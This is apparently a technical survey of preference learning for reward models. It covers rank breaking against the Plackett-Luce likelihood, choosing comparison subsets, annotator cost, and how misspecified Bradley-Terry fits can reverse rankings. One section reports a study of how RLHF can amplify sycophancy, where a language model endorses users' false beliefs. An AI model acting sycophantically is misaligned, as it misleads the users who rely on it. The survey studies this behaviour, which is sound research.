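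Zhu and colleagues compared the full likelihood with rank breaking in a simulation with rankings of four and nine candidates. They drew three-dimensional features and weights from a normal distribution and applied both methods to between 10 and 500 rankings. Both estimates converged, but the full likelihood had the smaller error, and the gap was wider for nine candidates. In their finite-sample analysis, however, the error bound grows with K for the full likelihood but not for rank breaking, which they attribute to a loose proof.

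A larger practical problem is the standard error. An analyst who treats the pairs as independent reports a variance of H⁻¹, but with equal utilities the true variance is (K + 1)/3 times as large, so for rankings of nine items the reported standard errors are too small by a factor of 1.8. Collecting more rankings does not fix this, but the analyst can correct the standard errors by using the formula for V or by resampling whole rankings instead of individual pairs.

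Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, report that the rank-breaking version of their algorithm ran faster and performed better than the Plackett-Luce version. This doesn't contradict Zhu and colleagues' result, because the algorithm updates its estimate in small steps after each ranking and never computes the maximum likelihood estimate.

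A second advantage is that rank breaking assumes less about how people build a ranking. Suppose someone ranks from the bottom up, picking the worst candidate first with probability proportional to exp(−utility). Every pairwise probability stays the same, but the probability of the order A, C, B rises from 17.9% to 21.6%. The rank-breaking estimate still converges to the true weight of 1, while the full-likelihood estimate converges to about 0.95.

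### Which pairs to keep

With partial rankings, analysts have to decide which pairs to extract, and keeping only the pair that people explicitly put in order gives the wrong answer. Suppose people rank their top two out of A, B and C. When B and C are the top two, B comes first in only 55% of cases, although it beats C 73% of the time in a direct comparison.

The bias comes from selection, because B and C are the top two only when A comes last. After B is chosen first, C has a 12% probability of beating A, whereas B has a 27% probability of beating A after C is chosen first. The data therefore contain too many rankings with C first. With the single feature from before, the fitted weight converges to 0.63 instead of 1, and more rankings only narrow the confidence interval around 0.63.

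A consistent method pairs each chosen candidate with every other candidate available at that step, including those the person never ranked. If someone picks B first and C second from A, B and C, the analyst extracts B over C, B over A and C over A. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, show why this works for winner-only feedback. Under independence of irrelevant alternatives, when the winner of a subset is either B or C, it is B with the same probability as in a direct comparison of the two, whatever else was in the subset. They prove that B's observed share of these wins approaches that probability even if an algorithm uses earlier results to choose the subsets. Top-m feedback is a series of such choices, so the same argument applies to it.

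For full rankings, this method extracts all the pairs. Keeping only adjacent pairs to avoid redundancy brings the bias back. When A and C are adjacent, A is ahead in 81% of cases instead of 88%. Analysts can safely discard pairs at random, because then the ranking doesn't affect which pairs they keep.

### How much a larger subset helps

When n candidates have equal utility, picking the best one carries information equal to (1 − 1/n) times the variance of their features. The factor is 1/2 for a pair and stays below 1 for any n. A ranking is a series of such choices from a shrinking list, so its information is the sum of the information from each choice. The table shows the average information in one response, relative to one pairwise comparison, for candidates with equal utility and randomly drawn features.

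| Candidates shown | Winner only | Top two | Full ranking | Pairs in a full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 6 |
| 7 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 8.8 | 21 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 12.3 | 36 |

Asking only for the winner of a larger subset gives at most twice as much information as comparing a random pair, and the gain over a well-chosen pair can be much smaller. For candidates A, B and C with utilities 2, 1 and 0, choosing from all three gives information of 0.424, while comparing A with C gives 0.420.

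Saha and Gopalan prove a more general version of this result for n items without features, where the algorithm chooses which k items to show in each round. The goal is to find an item that beats the best one with a probability above 1/2 − ε, and to succeed with probability at least 1 − δ. With winner-only feedback, the number of rounds needed is of order

(n/ε²) log(1/δ),

whatever the subset size. With top-m feedback, it is smaller by a factor of m. Logarithmic factors aside, their algorithms reach both rates.

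Their second paper, *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018), finds the same pattern for ranking all n items, and one of its algorithms shows why. The algorithm picks a reference item, divides the others into about n/(k − 1) groups, and adds the reference item to each group, so larger subsets mean fewer groups. But in a group of k similar items, a given item or the reference item wins only about 2/k of the rounds, and the others provide no evidence about that pair. The algorithm therefore shows each group a number of times proportional to k. The total number of rounds is proportional to nk/(k − 1), which falls by less than half as k grows, in line with the winner-only column of the table.

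This conclusion also holds when candidates have features. *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Contextual Preference Bandits* (Saha, 2021) studies a *contextual bandit*, in which an algorithm repeatedly receives a new set of candidates with d known features, shows q of them to a user, and learns only from which one the user chooses. Utility is linear in the features, and regret here depends on the average utility of the candidates shown. The paper proves that, for any q, no algorithm can guarantee total regret below order √(dT) over T rounds, and it gives an algorithm that matches this rate up to logarithmic factors.

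Saha's lower bound applies to the hardest cases. Saha suggests that larger subsets may help when candidates clearly differ in quality, but leaves the question open. The main experiments test only the pairwise algorithms, so they do not measure how much larger subsets help in typical cases.

Gupta, Saha and Katariya (2021), in *Pure Exploration with Structured Preference Feedback*, seem to find the opposite. They give two algorithms that identify the best candidate from winner-only feedback, using on the order of d²/(KΔ²) queries, where Δ measures the gap in utility. This bound falls as K grows, but it is an upper limit on the queries these algorithms need, so it doesn't show that a good pairwise algorithm would need more.

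For full rankings in context, the earlier theory was misleading. Lee, Yi and Oh list three earlier error bounds, including the one by Zhu and colleagues, that grow with K², K³ and K³, as if longer rankings made learning harder. They trace this to the analysis and prove that, with rankings of K candidates in each of T rounds, their own algorithm's loss is at most of order

d / √(KT),

up to logarithmic factors. Going from pairs to rankings of eight halves this bound, which would otherwise take four times as many rounds. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on d/(K√T), so the true benefit of longer rankings could be larger than their bound implies.

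These results all assume the Plackett-Luce model, except possibly those of Gupta and colleagues, who describe the feedback only as a noisy winner. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026) compares winner-only feedback with full rankings for a broader family of noise distributions that includes the normal. The effect of top-m feedback in that family is still an open question.

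### Choosing which candidates to show

If annotators can rank only a few candidates out of many, some subsets will be much more informative than others. In *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024) choose subsets using a *D-optimal design*, which assigns each possible subset a probability of being shown. For each subset, they sum zzᵀ over all pairs of candidates, where z is the difference between the two candidates' features. Averaging these sums, weighted by the design's probabilities, gives a matrix V. The D-optimal design maximizes the determinant of V, which roughly minimizes the volume of the region of plausible weights.

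There are about 17 trillion ways to pick ten answers from 100, so a computer can't consider them all. The *Frank-Wolfe method* improves a design step by step, each time moving some probability to the subset that raises the logarithm of the determinant fastest. This is the subset whose pairs the current design covers worst, as measured by the total of zᵀV⁻¹z over those pairs.

Thekumparampil and colleagues' algorithm, DopeWolfe, searches for this subset in a new random sample at each step. It computes zᵀV⁻¹z only once per step for each of the 4,950 pairs of answers, then scores a subset by adding the stored values.

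They first tested DopeWolfe on simulated rankings of two or three answers, generated by a Plackett-Luce model with 100 features. The answers came from three question-answering datasets. Two supplied one question each with 100 possible answers, and the third, Nectar, supplied 30,000 questions with seven answers each. With 100 to 1,000 rankings, the fitted model put fewer pairs in the wrong order when DopeWolfe chose the subsets than when the researchers chose them at random or with either of two clustering methods. On Nectar, they report that DopeWolfe cut the number of rankings needed by an order of magnitude.

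DopeWolfe again did better than random choice when tested on the real rankings recorded in the two datasets with 100 answers per question. Errors fell under both methods as the subsets got larger. Running DopeWolfe for 1,000 steps to choose among the 161,700 possible subsets of three took 27 minutes, although about 100 steps were usually enough.

The simulated test favors the design because the true utility was linear in the features. When the true utility is not linear, a D-optimal design can hide the linear model's error. For example, if length is the only feature, the optimal design for pairs always compares the shortest answer with the longest, because their lengths differ most. These comparisons cannot reveal a preference for medium length, however many are collected.

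*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* applies the same approach to lists of items and covers annotators who either rate or rank the items. In both papers, the design depends only on features, so it can use comparisons on pairs whose outcome is nearly certain.

Lee, Yi and Oh instead choose a new subset for each context, using the weights estimated so far. Their algorithm starts with the most informative pair and adds candidates one at a time until the next one would lower the average uncertainty per candidate. The rank-breaking version weights each pair by σ(1 − σ), which is close to zero when the winner is predictable.

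*Contextual preselection* is the task of choosing a shortlist for each context. In a recommender system, the shortlist also has to serve the user, so Saha's algorithm for subsets favors good candidates over informative ones. It starts with a promising candidate and repeatedly adds the strongest challenger to those already on the list.

### What a ranking costs the annotator

The theoretical results measure the number of rounds but not how long each one takes. Zhu and colleagues assume that K is small because people find it hard to compare many items at once, and cite a recommendation to show no more than seven.

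According to the table above, a ranking of seven responses carries as much information as 8.8 pairwise comparisons, but sorting seven items can take 13 pairwise judgments. If judging takes most of the annotator's time, full rankings save none. They do reduce reading, because the annotator reads seven responses instead of about 18, and for long responses this could easily matter more than the extra judgments.

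AI labelers don't get tired, so they offer a cleaner test of whether the longer rankings themselves help. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) used GPT-5.6 Luna to compare images of a simulated robot arm by how close it was to completing a task. They trained a reward model on these labels, then used it to train the robot. Each method in the table made 728 requests to GPT-5.6 Luna, four in each of 182 rounds. The table shows the average success rate over five training runs.

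| Labels and fitting method | Open a drawer | Close a door | Press a button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, Bradley-Terry | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Rankings of 3, Plackett-Luce | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Rankings of 3, rank breaking | 83% | 44% | 36% |
| Rankings of 4, Plackett-Luce | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Rankings of 4, rank breaking | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| Rankings of 5, Plackett-Luce | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Rankings of 5, rank breaking | 89% | 47% | 7% |
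| True reward, no labels | 86% | 100% | 88% |

A ranking of five contains ten pairs, but rankings did not consistently improve on single pairs. Averaged over the three tasks, single pairs reached 55% and the six ranking methods reached between 45% and 60%. The standard errors of the individual averages were as high as 22 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The drawer task is also a poor test of the labels, because several methods did at least as well on it as training on the true reward.

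Katkuri and colleagues also tested whether the Plackett-Luce likelihood differed from rank breaking on the same kind of rankings. Only one of nine comparisons, the button task with rankings of five, had a p-value below 0.05, and correcting for the number of tests raised that p-value from 0.045 to 0.405. The Plackett-Luce likelihood has only a small theoretical advantage for such short rankings, so five runs per method were unlikely to detect it.

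With one request per round instead of four, each for a ranking of three, the average success rate on the drawer task fell to 49% for Plackett-Luce and 55% for rank breaking. Individual runs ranged from 0% to 85% for Plackett-Luce and from 0% to 100% for rank breaking.

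## What does the fit converge to when the model is wrong?

With a correct model and informative comparisons, the fitted weights approach the true weights θ* as data accumulate. If no weights reproduce the true choice probabilities, the model is *misspecified* and there is no θ* to approach. The estimates usually still converge to a definite value, which depends partly on which pairs people compared.

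### The closest member of the family

White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, asked whether the maximum likelihood estimate still converges when the model is wrong, and whether the limit means anything. The statisticians Berk and Huber had each studied convergence under wrong models in the 1960s, and White developed a general theory of it.

Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, gives the core of the argument in a few lines. Let g be the true distribution of an observation and f_θ the distribution that the model gives it. As data accumulate, the average log-likelihood approaches its expected value under g, which splits into two parts:

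E_g[log f_θ] = E_g[log g] − KL(g‖f_θ).

The first part does not depend on θ, so maximizing the likelihood amounts to minimizing the KL divergence between the truth and the model. The member of the family with the smallest divergence is the *KL projection* of the truth. If this member is unique and some technical conditions hold, the estimate converges to it.

A fit can converge to a limit that is not useful. *Likelihood with an incorrect model* (Breheny, 2025) fits a normal curve to data from a skewed gamma distribution. The fitted curve ends up with the right mean and variance but cannot match the skewness, because normal curves are symmetric. White likewise warns that the limit may not equal the quantity the analyst wants.

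Setting the gradient to zero shows that the limiting fit of the linear Bradley-Terry model reproduces the average difference between the winner's features and the loser's. If each candidate has its own free utility, the fit therefore reproduces each candidate's overall share of wins. It may still get the probabilities for individual pairs wrong, as well as the order of the candidates.

### Common pairs count for more

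Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out the projection for pairwise comparisons. Let ω be the true probability that y beats y′ in context x, and let q be the probability that the model gives. The average negative log-likelihood of the answers to this one question is

−ω log q − (1 − ω) log(1 − q) = entropy(ω) + KL(ω‖q).

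The entropy measures how much the answers themselves vary, which no model can change. The second term is the cost of predicting q when the truth is ω, and it is zero only if the two are equal. Averaging over all the questions that annotators answer gives the loss that the fit minimizes:

L(θ) = C + E[KL(ω‖q_θ)].

The constant C collects the entropies. The expectation runs over the *comparison distribution*, which records how often annotators see each pair in each context, whatever they answer. (The full statement multiplies the expectation by the share of comparisons between two different responses, which is normally 1.)

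If some θ matches every ω, the second term can reach zero and the fit recovers the true probability for every pair that people compare. The comparison distribution then affects only how quickly this happens. If no θ matches them all, an error on a common pair adds more to the loss than the same error on a rare one, so the fit reduces errors on common pairs even when this increases errors on rare ones. Changing how often annotators see each pair can then change the estimated utilities, even if nobody's preferences change.

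*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) proves that direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on the comparisons, also computes a KL projection, weighted by how many times each pair appears in the data. If the language model cannot represent the true utility, the projection can reverse preferences, and training can lower the average reward.

### Three candidates, two rankings

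Suppose a, b and c are a short, a medium and a long answer, with lengths 0, 1 and 2. Their true utilities are 0, 2 and 1, so the true order from best to worst is b, c, a. Choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The analyst's only mistake is to assume that utility is θ times length, which allows only two strict orders: c, b, a if θ is positive and a, b, c if it is negative.

Let w_ab, w_ac and w_bc be the shares of comparisons that go to each pair. With unlimited data, the fitted weight solves

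w_ab(0.881 − σ(θ)) + 2w_ac(0.731 − σ(2θ)) + w_bc(0.269 − σ(θ)) = 0.

Each bracket is the true probability that the longer answer wins minus the model's probability. The solution would be 2 if annotators compared only a and b, 0.5 if they compared only a and c, and −1 if they compared only b and c. With a mixture of pairs, the solution is a compromise among these values.

If all three pairs are equally common, the equation reduces to σ(θ) + σ(2θ) = 1.306, and the weight tends to 0.43. If 80% of comparisons are between b and c, with 10% for each of the other pairs, the equation becomes 0.9σ(θ) + 0.2σ(2θ) = 0.449, and the weight tends to −0.31.

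| | Truth | Pairs equally common | 80% between b and c |
|---|---|---|---|
| b beats a | 88% | 60% | 42% |
| c beats a | 73% | 70% | 35% |
| b beats c | 73% | 40% | 58% |
| **Order** | **b, c, a** | **c, b, a** | **a, b, c** |

The model fitted to the second dataset ranks the worst candidate first. With one feature, the fitted weight has the same sign as the winner's length minus the loser's, averaged over all comparisons. When the pairs are equally common, the winner is 0.41 units longer on average. When most comparisons are between b and c, the winner is 0.20 units shorter on average, because b, which is shorter, usually beats c. If the other two pairs stay as common as each other, the weight changes sign once b and c account for about 65% of comparisons.

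Even a careful analyst could easily collect the second dataset, by using most of the comparisons to find out which of the two best candidates, b and c, is better. A D-optimal design, which would compare only a and c, has a different problem. The model would fit the data perfectly with a weight of 0.5 but would still rank c above b.

### Why the output looks normal

An analyst would probably first check the model's accuracy, meaning how often the candidate with the higher fitted utility wins. It is 63% for the first dataset and 62% for the second. Someone who knew the true order could reach 78% and 75%, but the analyst doesn't know that, and even a perfect model could have an accuracy of 63% if the annotators were noisier. The fitted probabilities imply accuracies of 64% and 59%, close enough to the observed values that the analyst would have no reason to suspect the model. Testing on new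 comparisons from the same distribution wouldn't reveal the problem either.

The standard errors look even better. With 10,000 comparisons, the usual formula gives 0.015 for the first dataset and 0.018 for the second. The 95% confidence intervals run from 0.40 to 0.46 and from −0.35 to −0.28, so the two analysts would disagree about the sign of the weight, and each would be almost certain of their answer. With a million comparisons, each interval would be a tenth as wide and they would still disagree. When poor coverage causes the error, as in Zhu and colleagues' four-candidate example, a large standard error reveals the problem. Here the standard error is small because the data determine the projection precisely.

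The error carries over to a policy trained on the fitted utility. Suppose the reference policy picks each answer a third of the time, and training uses the KL penalty described earlier with η = 1. The average true utility then rises from 1.00 to 1.11 with the first fitted weight, but falls to 0.88 with the second. For the second dataset, the order a, b, c is worse than its reverse for choosing an answer, even though it predicts the comparisons better. The reverse, which is the only other possible order, would predict only 38% of them correctly.

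In this small example, a table of win rates would reveal the error, because the first model predicts that b beats c 40% of the time, but b actually wins 73% of the time. Preference datasets for language models rarely repeat a pair often enough to build such a table, so detecting the error requires a less direct test.

### Robust standard errors fix the width, not the target

The usual standard errors assume that the model is correct. The *sandwich estimator*, which produces what analysts call *robust* standard errors, drops this assumption. It estimates the variance of the weights from n comparisons as

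H⁻¹JH⁻¹ / n,

the same formula that corrects the standard errors for rank breaking. H is the average curvature of the negative log-likelihood, and J is the average of the squared gradient from one comparison. In Breheny's explanation, H (the "bread") measures how sensitive the gradient is to the parameters, and J (the "meat") measures how random the gradient is.

When length is the only feature, a pair whose lengths differ by z contributes σ(1 − σ)z² to H and (ω(1 − ω) + (ω − σ)²)z² to J, where σ is the model's probability and ω is the true one. If σ = ω for every pair, H equals J and the formula reduces to the usual one.

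| | Fitted weight | H | J | Usual standard error | Robust standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs equally common | 0.43 | 0.439 | 0.427 | 0.0151 | 0.0149 |
| 80% between b and c | −0.31 | 0.310 | 0.345 | 0.0180 | 0.0189 |

The correction is tiny in both cases. In the first dataset, for instance, the answers about b and c are more surprising than the model predicts, while the answers about a and b are less surprising, and these differences largely cancel.

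The robust standard error can also be much larger or much smaller than the usual one. In *Models as Approximations I*, Buja, Brown and colleagues (2019) fitted a linear regression to the number of homeless people in each of 505 Los Angeles census tracts. The robust standard error was 1.84 times the usual one for the percentage of industrial land, but only 0.58 times the usual one for median income. The effect of industrial land looked clearly different from zero with the usual standard error, but not with the robust one.

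Even a perfect correction leaves the interval centered on 0.43 or −0.31. A robust 95% interval contains the KL projection in about 95% of large datasets, but the projection changes with the comparison distribution. Buja and colleagues describe the same effect in regression. When the true relationship is curved, the slope of the best straight line depends on where the data fall, so researchers who sample different ranges are estimating different slopes. They also explain that resampling whole observations solves the same problem as the sandwich estimator. Intervals from resampling votes, as in the study of the French chatbot arena, therefore have the same limitation.

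Statisticians disagree about how useful robust standard errors are. The argument for them, as Breheny reports it, is that they agree with the usual standard errors in large samples if the model is right and offer protection if it is wrong. David Freedman, whom Breheny quotes, objected that it is unclear why anyone should care about "the variance of an estimator for the wrong parameter". King and Roberts (2015), in *How Robust Standard Errors Expose Methodological Problems They Do Not Fix*, argue that if a model is wrong enough to make the two kinds of standard error diverge, it is very optimistic to assume that nothing else is biased.

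For preference data, the two sides are mostly right about different cases. Rank breaking applied to full Plackett-Luce rankings estimates the correct weights and gets only their uncertainty wrong, which a robust standard error corrects. Freedman's objection applies to the example with three answers. That example also shows that King and Roberts's warning sign can be absent, because the two kinds of standard error differ by less than 6% even though both rankings are wrong.

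### When no utility fits at all

A single utility explains every choice among the three answers, and the analyst could recover it by adding squared length as a feature. The comparison distribution would then no longer affect the limit. Real utilities that are not linear in the chosen features raise further problems. Better features can help with these, but not with preferences that don't fit any utility.

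Pukdee and colleagues give an exact condition. Let P(x, y, y′) be the share of all comparisons that take place in context x and in which y beats y′. Some utility fits the data if and only if there is a positive function h such that, for every pair that people compare,

P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′).

The utility is then log h. The condition implies that the odds around any loop of candidates multiply to 1. For the three answers, the odds are 7.39 for b over a, 0.37 for a over c and 0.37 for c over b, which multiply to 1. But if people preferred a to b, b to c and c to a, each with probability 73%, the product would be about 20, and no utility could fit these preferences.

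If those three pairs were equally common, the fitted utilities would all be equal, which is a reasonable summary of a circular preference. But if annotators compared a and b more often than the other two pairs, the fit would rank a first, c second and b last, entirely because of that imbalance.

The condition can fail only where the compared pairs form a loop. If annotators see only the same two responses to each prompt, some utility always fits, although it may not be linear in the features.

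Pukdee and colleagues also describe how to build a dataset that the Bradley-Terry model is guaranteed to fit. The model is correct if the winner and the loser are drawn independently, given the context, from two separate distributions. The utility of a response is then the logarithm of its probability under the winners' distribution divided by its probability under the losers'. A developer can arrange this by pairing responses from a "good" generator with responses from a "bad" one. The fitted utility then measures how much more likely the good generator is than the bad one to produce a response, so it is only as meaningful as the choice of generators.

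They suggest treating strong dependence between the winning and losing responses as a warning sign, for example when someone creates the winner by editing the loser. This can be a false alarm, because independence is sufficient but not necessary. If a researcher picks pairs uniformly at random and annotators choose exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, the winner and loser are generally dependent even though the model is correct.

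### Utilities that converge while probabilities stay wrong

To test the projection result, Pukdee and colleagues created artificial comparisons among 16 items, each serving as both a context and a response. In one version, a Bradley-Terry model with a known utility generated the choices. In the other, they added as many as 20 loops per context. A loop gives response A extra wins over B, B the same number over C, and C the same number over A. Each response gains equal numbers of wins and losses, so the projection stays at the original utility even though no utility fits the data any longer.

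The table shows averages over five runs. The utility error is the root-mean-square distance from the original utility, and the probability error is the average absolute error in percentage points.

| Comparisons | Utility error, no loops | Utility error, loops | Probability error, no loops | Probability error, loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 6.9 | 10.2 |
| 8,192 | 0.152 | 0.150 | 4.3 | 8.1 |
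| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 2.8 | 6.6 |

The fitted utility approached the original equally well with and without loops. The probability error fell to 2.8 points without loops but was still 6.6 points with loops, and more data cannot remove most of that larger error.

The researchers balanced the loops so that the projection would not change. The experiment therefore tests the theory well but is a poor guide to how much harm misspecification does. If they had kept the same preferences but changed how often each pair appeared, the loops would generally have been unbalanced, and the fitted utility would have converged to something else.

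### A preference that changes sign

When loops are not balanced, the fit can also reverse a preference averaged over groups of responses. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) construct an example in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, which studies *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to endorse a user's false beliefs. They measure annotators' bias as the average log-odds that a response agreeing with the user beats one correcting the user. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, this average equals the mean fitted utility of the agreeing responses minus that of the correcting ones. When this difference is positive, mildly optimizing the fitted utility makes the language model more sycophantic.

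The counterexample has two agreeing responses, A1 and A2, and two correcting ones, C1 and C2. The language model produces A1 with probability 10%, A2 with 50%, C1 with 30% and C2 with 10%, and these probabilities also determine how often each pair appears.

| Pair | Share of mixed pairs | Agreeing response wins | Log-odds | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and C1 | 12.5% | 41.4% | −0.35 | 40% |
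| A1 and C2 | 4.2% | 12.6% | −1.94 | 50% |
| A2 and C1 | 62.5% | 35.6% | −0.59 | 47% |
| A2 and C2 | 20.8% | 98.0% | 3.89 | 58% |

The average log-odds is +0.316, which indicates a bias towards agreement. But the fitted utilities average 0.066 lower for the agreeing responses, so mildly optimizing them would make the model less sycophantic.

The cause is a loop in the preferences. A2 beats C2 98% of the time, C2 beats C1 94% of the time, and C1 beats A2 64% of the time. No utility can reproduce all three results, and the fit reduces A2's chance of beating C2 from 98% to 58%. This removes most of the large positive term that made the average log-odds positive.

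However, the reversal depends on which average we take. Agreeing responses win only 48% of the mixed comparisons, and the fitted model reproduces this figure exactly because it preserves each response's overall share of wins. The fitted utility is therefore consistent with the average win rate but contradicts the average log-odds, which a single lopsided pair dominates. Shapira and colleagues also chose the probabilities to make their point, so the example shows that such a reversal is possible but not how common it is.

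They also prove a condition that rules the reversal out. Let ε be the average error in the fitted probabilities for mixed pairs, and suppose that all the true and fitted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. The gap in fitted utility is then certain to be positive if the average log-odds is greater than

ε / (δ(1 − δ)).

If the probabilities stay between 20% and 80% and the average error is 5 percentage points, an average log-odds above 0.31 is enough. In the counterexample, the average error is 17 points and one probability is 98%, so the threshold is about 8.8, while the actual average log-odds is 0.316.

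## Does a wrong noise model spoil the ranking?

Suppose that utility is linear in the known features and the same for everyone, and only the noise model is wrong. The effect on the ranking then depends on where the noise comes from. If the chance of a mistake depends only on the utility gap between two candidates, the model has the wrong link function but often still ranks candidates correctly. If some features are harder to judge than others, the fitted model can reverse the ranking while matching the data perfectly.

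### When a wrong link does no harm

Let z be the feature difference between two candidates and u = θ*·z their true utility gap. The better candidate wins more than half the time, but its win rate doesn't follow the logistic curve. Li and Duan (1989), in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, proved that fitting the wrong curve can still recover the direction of the weights. The estimate converges to cθ* for some number c if three conditions hold:

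- The loss is a convex function of the fitted gap, as it is for the Bradley-Terry model.
- The expected loss has a proper minimum.
- For any weights b, the average of b·z among comparisons with the same true gap u is a linear function of u.

The last condition holds if the feature differences have an *elliptical* distribution, one whose contours of equal density are ellipses. The normal distribution is the standard example.

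Park and Weisberg (1995), in *Fisher Consistency of GEE Models Under Link Misspecification*, give a short proof. Write L(b·z, y) for the loss on a comparison with outcome y, and suppose that z averages zero, as it does when the order of presentation is random. Once we know u, the rest of z tells us nothing more about y. The average of a convex function is at least the function of the average (Jensen's inequality), so

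E[L(b·z, y)] ≥ E[L(E[b·z | u], y)] = E[L(cu, y)].

Since cu = cθ*·z, some multiple of the true weights does at least as well as b. This is true for every b, so if the best weights are unique, they are a multiple of θ*.

The proof leaves open the sign of c, and a negative c would turn the whole ranking upside down. Chang, Park and Yan (2025), in *Slope Consistency of Quasi-Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Binary Choice Models*, point out this gap in the earlier work and prove that c is positive. For pairwise comparisons the reason is simple. If we move along the line cθ*, the slope of the expected log-likelihood at c = 0 is

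E[(P(win | u) − ½) u],

which is positive because better candidates win more than half the time. The log-likelihood is concave, so its maximum lies at a positive c.

The fitted probabilities may still be wrong, but multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking. Robust standard errors are also useful here, unlike in the example with three answer lengths. Chang and colleagues note that they give valid tests of hypotheses that don't depend on scale, such as whether two weights are equal.

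In *Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model*, Cramer (2005) tested logistic regression on simulated choices with two features, each with a true weight of 1. The estimated first weight averaged 1.01 with logistic noise, 0.96 with normal noise and 0.84 with noise that took only two values. The second weight was almost identical to the first in each case, so their ratio stayed close to 1 even with the most extreme noise. Cramer concludes that such analyses are quite robust to the wrong noise distribution. But the two features were independent and normally distributed, a case the theorem covers.

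### When the comparisons are uneven

Paul Ruud had derived a similar result for choice models in 1983. In *Consistent Estimation of Scaled Coefficients*, Stoker (1984) quotes Ruud as calling the conditions "too restrictive to be generally applicable". Preference data often violate them. A yes-or-no feature, such as whether an answer contains code, can differ between two answers only by −1, 0 or 1, so the feature differences don't follow an elliptical distribution.

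Park and Weisberg simulated one such failure by fitting a straight line to data with a quadratic link. When the two features had skewed exponential distributions and weights of 1 and −1, the estimated direction was off by 26 degrees on average. An error that large can make one of two equally important features look three times as important as the other. With weights of 1 and 1, the same features satisfy the linearity condition, and the estimates were about as good as with normally distributed features. A quadratic link can turn downwards, which a link function for preferences shouldn't do, so the size of the error may differ for preference data.

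A link that always rises can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the true weights are 1 and 1.2, and annotators click at random 10% of the time and otherwise follow the Bradley-Terry model. Each pair of candidates differs either by one unit in the first feature or by four units in the second. The better candidate wins 70.8% of the time when the first feature differs and 94.3% when the second does. The Bradley-Terry model converts these rates into utility gaps of 0.89 and 2.80. Dividing by the feature differences gives weights of 0.89 and 0.70, so the fit ranks candidate (1, 0) above candidate (0, 1), although (0, 1) is better.

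Random clicks cap the win rate at 95% however large the gap is, so they shrink large estimated gaps more than small ones. If annotators had compared both features in steps of one unit, both weights would have been too small but in the right order.

Analysts can sometimes fix the problem by weighting the comparisons so that the feature differences are approximately normally distributed. This requires estimating the distribution of the differences, which is feasible for a few features but not for the thousands in a reward model. Collecting comparisons with a suitable distribution of differences from the start is probably easier.

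### Learning only the order

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model can pick the best response without the right probabilities, as long as it puts the candidates in the right order (*order consistency*). They assume that annotators choose the better of two candidates with probability ξ(Δ), where Δ is the utility gap and ξ is any increasing function with values between 0.5 and 1. Logistic noise, normal noise and random clicking all fit this assumption.

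Under this assumption, no other order agrees with annotators more often than the true one, whatever the shape of ξ. Sun and colleagues prove a numerical version. If a learned order agrees with the annotators on at least a share 1 − δε of comparisons, with ε below 0.15, it agrees with the true utilities on at least a share

1 − 4ε − κ − δ,

where κ is the share of comparisons that are too close for annotators to judge reliably.

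This bound is weak. Even 99% agreement with the annotators guarantees at most 60% agreement with the truth. If annotators make mistakes in more than about 6% of comparisons, no model can agree with them often enough to bring the bound above zero. Agreement also gives little information about kinds of pairs that nobody compared. In the example with random clicks, any two positive weights agree with the annotators equally often, so we can't use accuracy to tell whether (1, 0) or (0, 1) is better.

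Sun and colleagues use order consistency to justify a simpler way of training reward models. They split each comparison into two examples, label one response a winner and the other a loser, and train an ordinary classifier to predict the label. The classifier's score estimates how likely a response is to beat a random opponent. If all the responses to a prompt face the same mix of opponents, this probability rises with utility under any increasing link, so ranking by it puts the responses in the right order.

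They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs, using responses from six language models to two sets of prompts. An existing reward model supplied the labels, with errors added. Each newly trained model then picked the best of 500 responses, and the existing reward model scored that choice without the added errors. The classifiers generally chose better responses than the Bradley-Terry models did, and their choices worsened less as the error rate rose towards 38%. The Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

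However, the simulated annotators in these runs chose the better response with probability σ(βΔ). This is exactly the Bradley-Terry model with every utility multiplied by β, so the runs did not test a wrong link. The classifiers' advantage must have had another cause, perhaps the way neural networks respond to noisy labels when data are limited.

### When some features are harder to judge

All the reassuring results assume that the noise depends only on the utility gap. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) proposes a method for training language models without knowing the link, but the method makes the same assumption. The link can have any increasing shape, but it must be the same for every prompt and every pair of responses.

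Suppose the two features are an answer's politeness and its accuracy, with true weights of 1 and 2. Accuracy is hard to check, so annotators judge differences in accuracy with four times as much noise as differences in politeness. They compare a polite answer (1, 0) and an accurate answer (0, 1) only with a baseline answer (0, 0).

| Answer compared with the baseline | True utility gap | Noise | Win rate | Fitted gap |
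|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 73.1% | 1.0 |
| Accurate (0, 1) | 2 | 4 | 62.2% | 0.5 |

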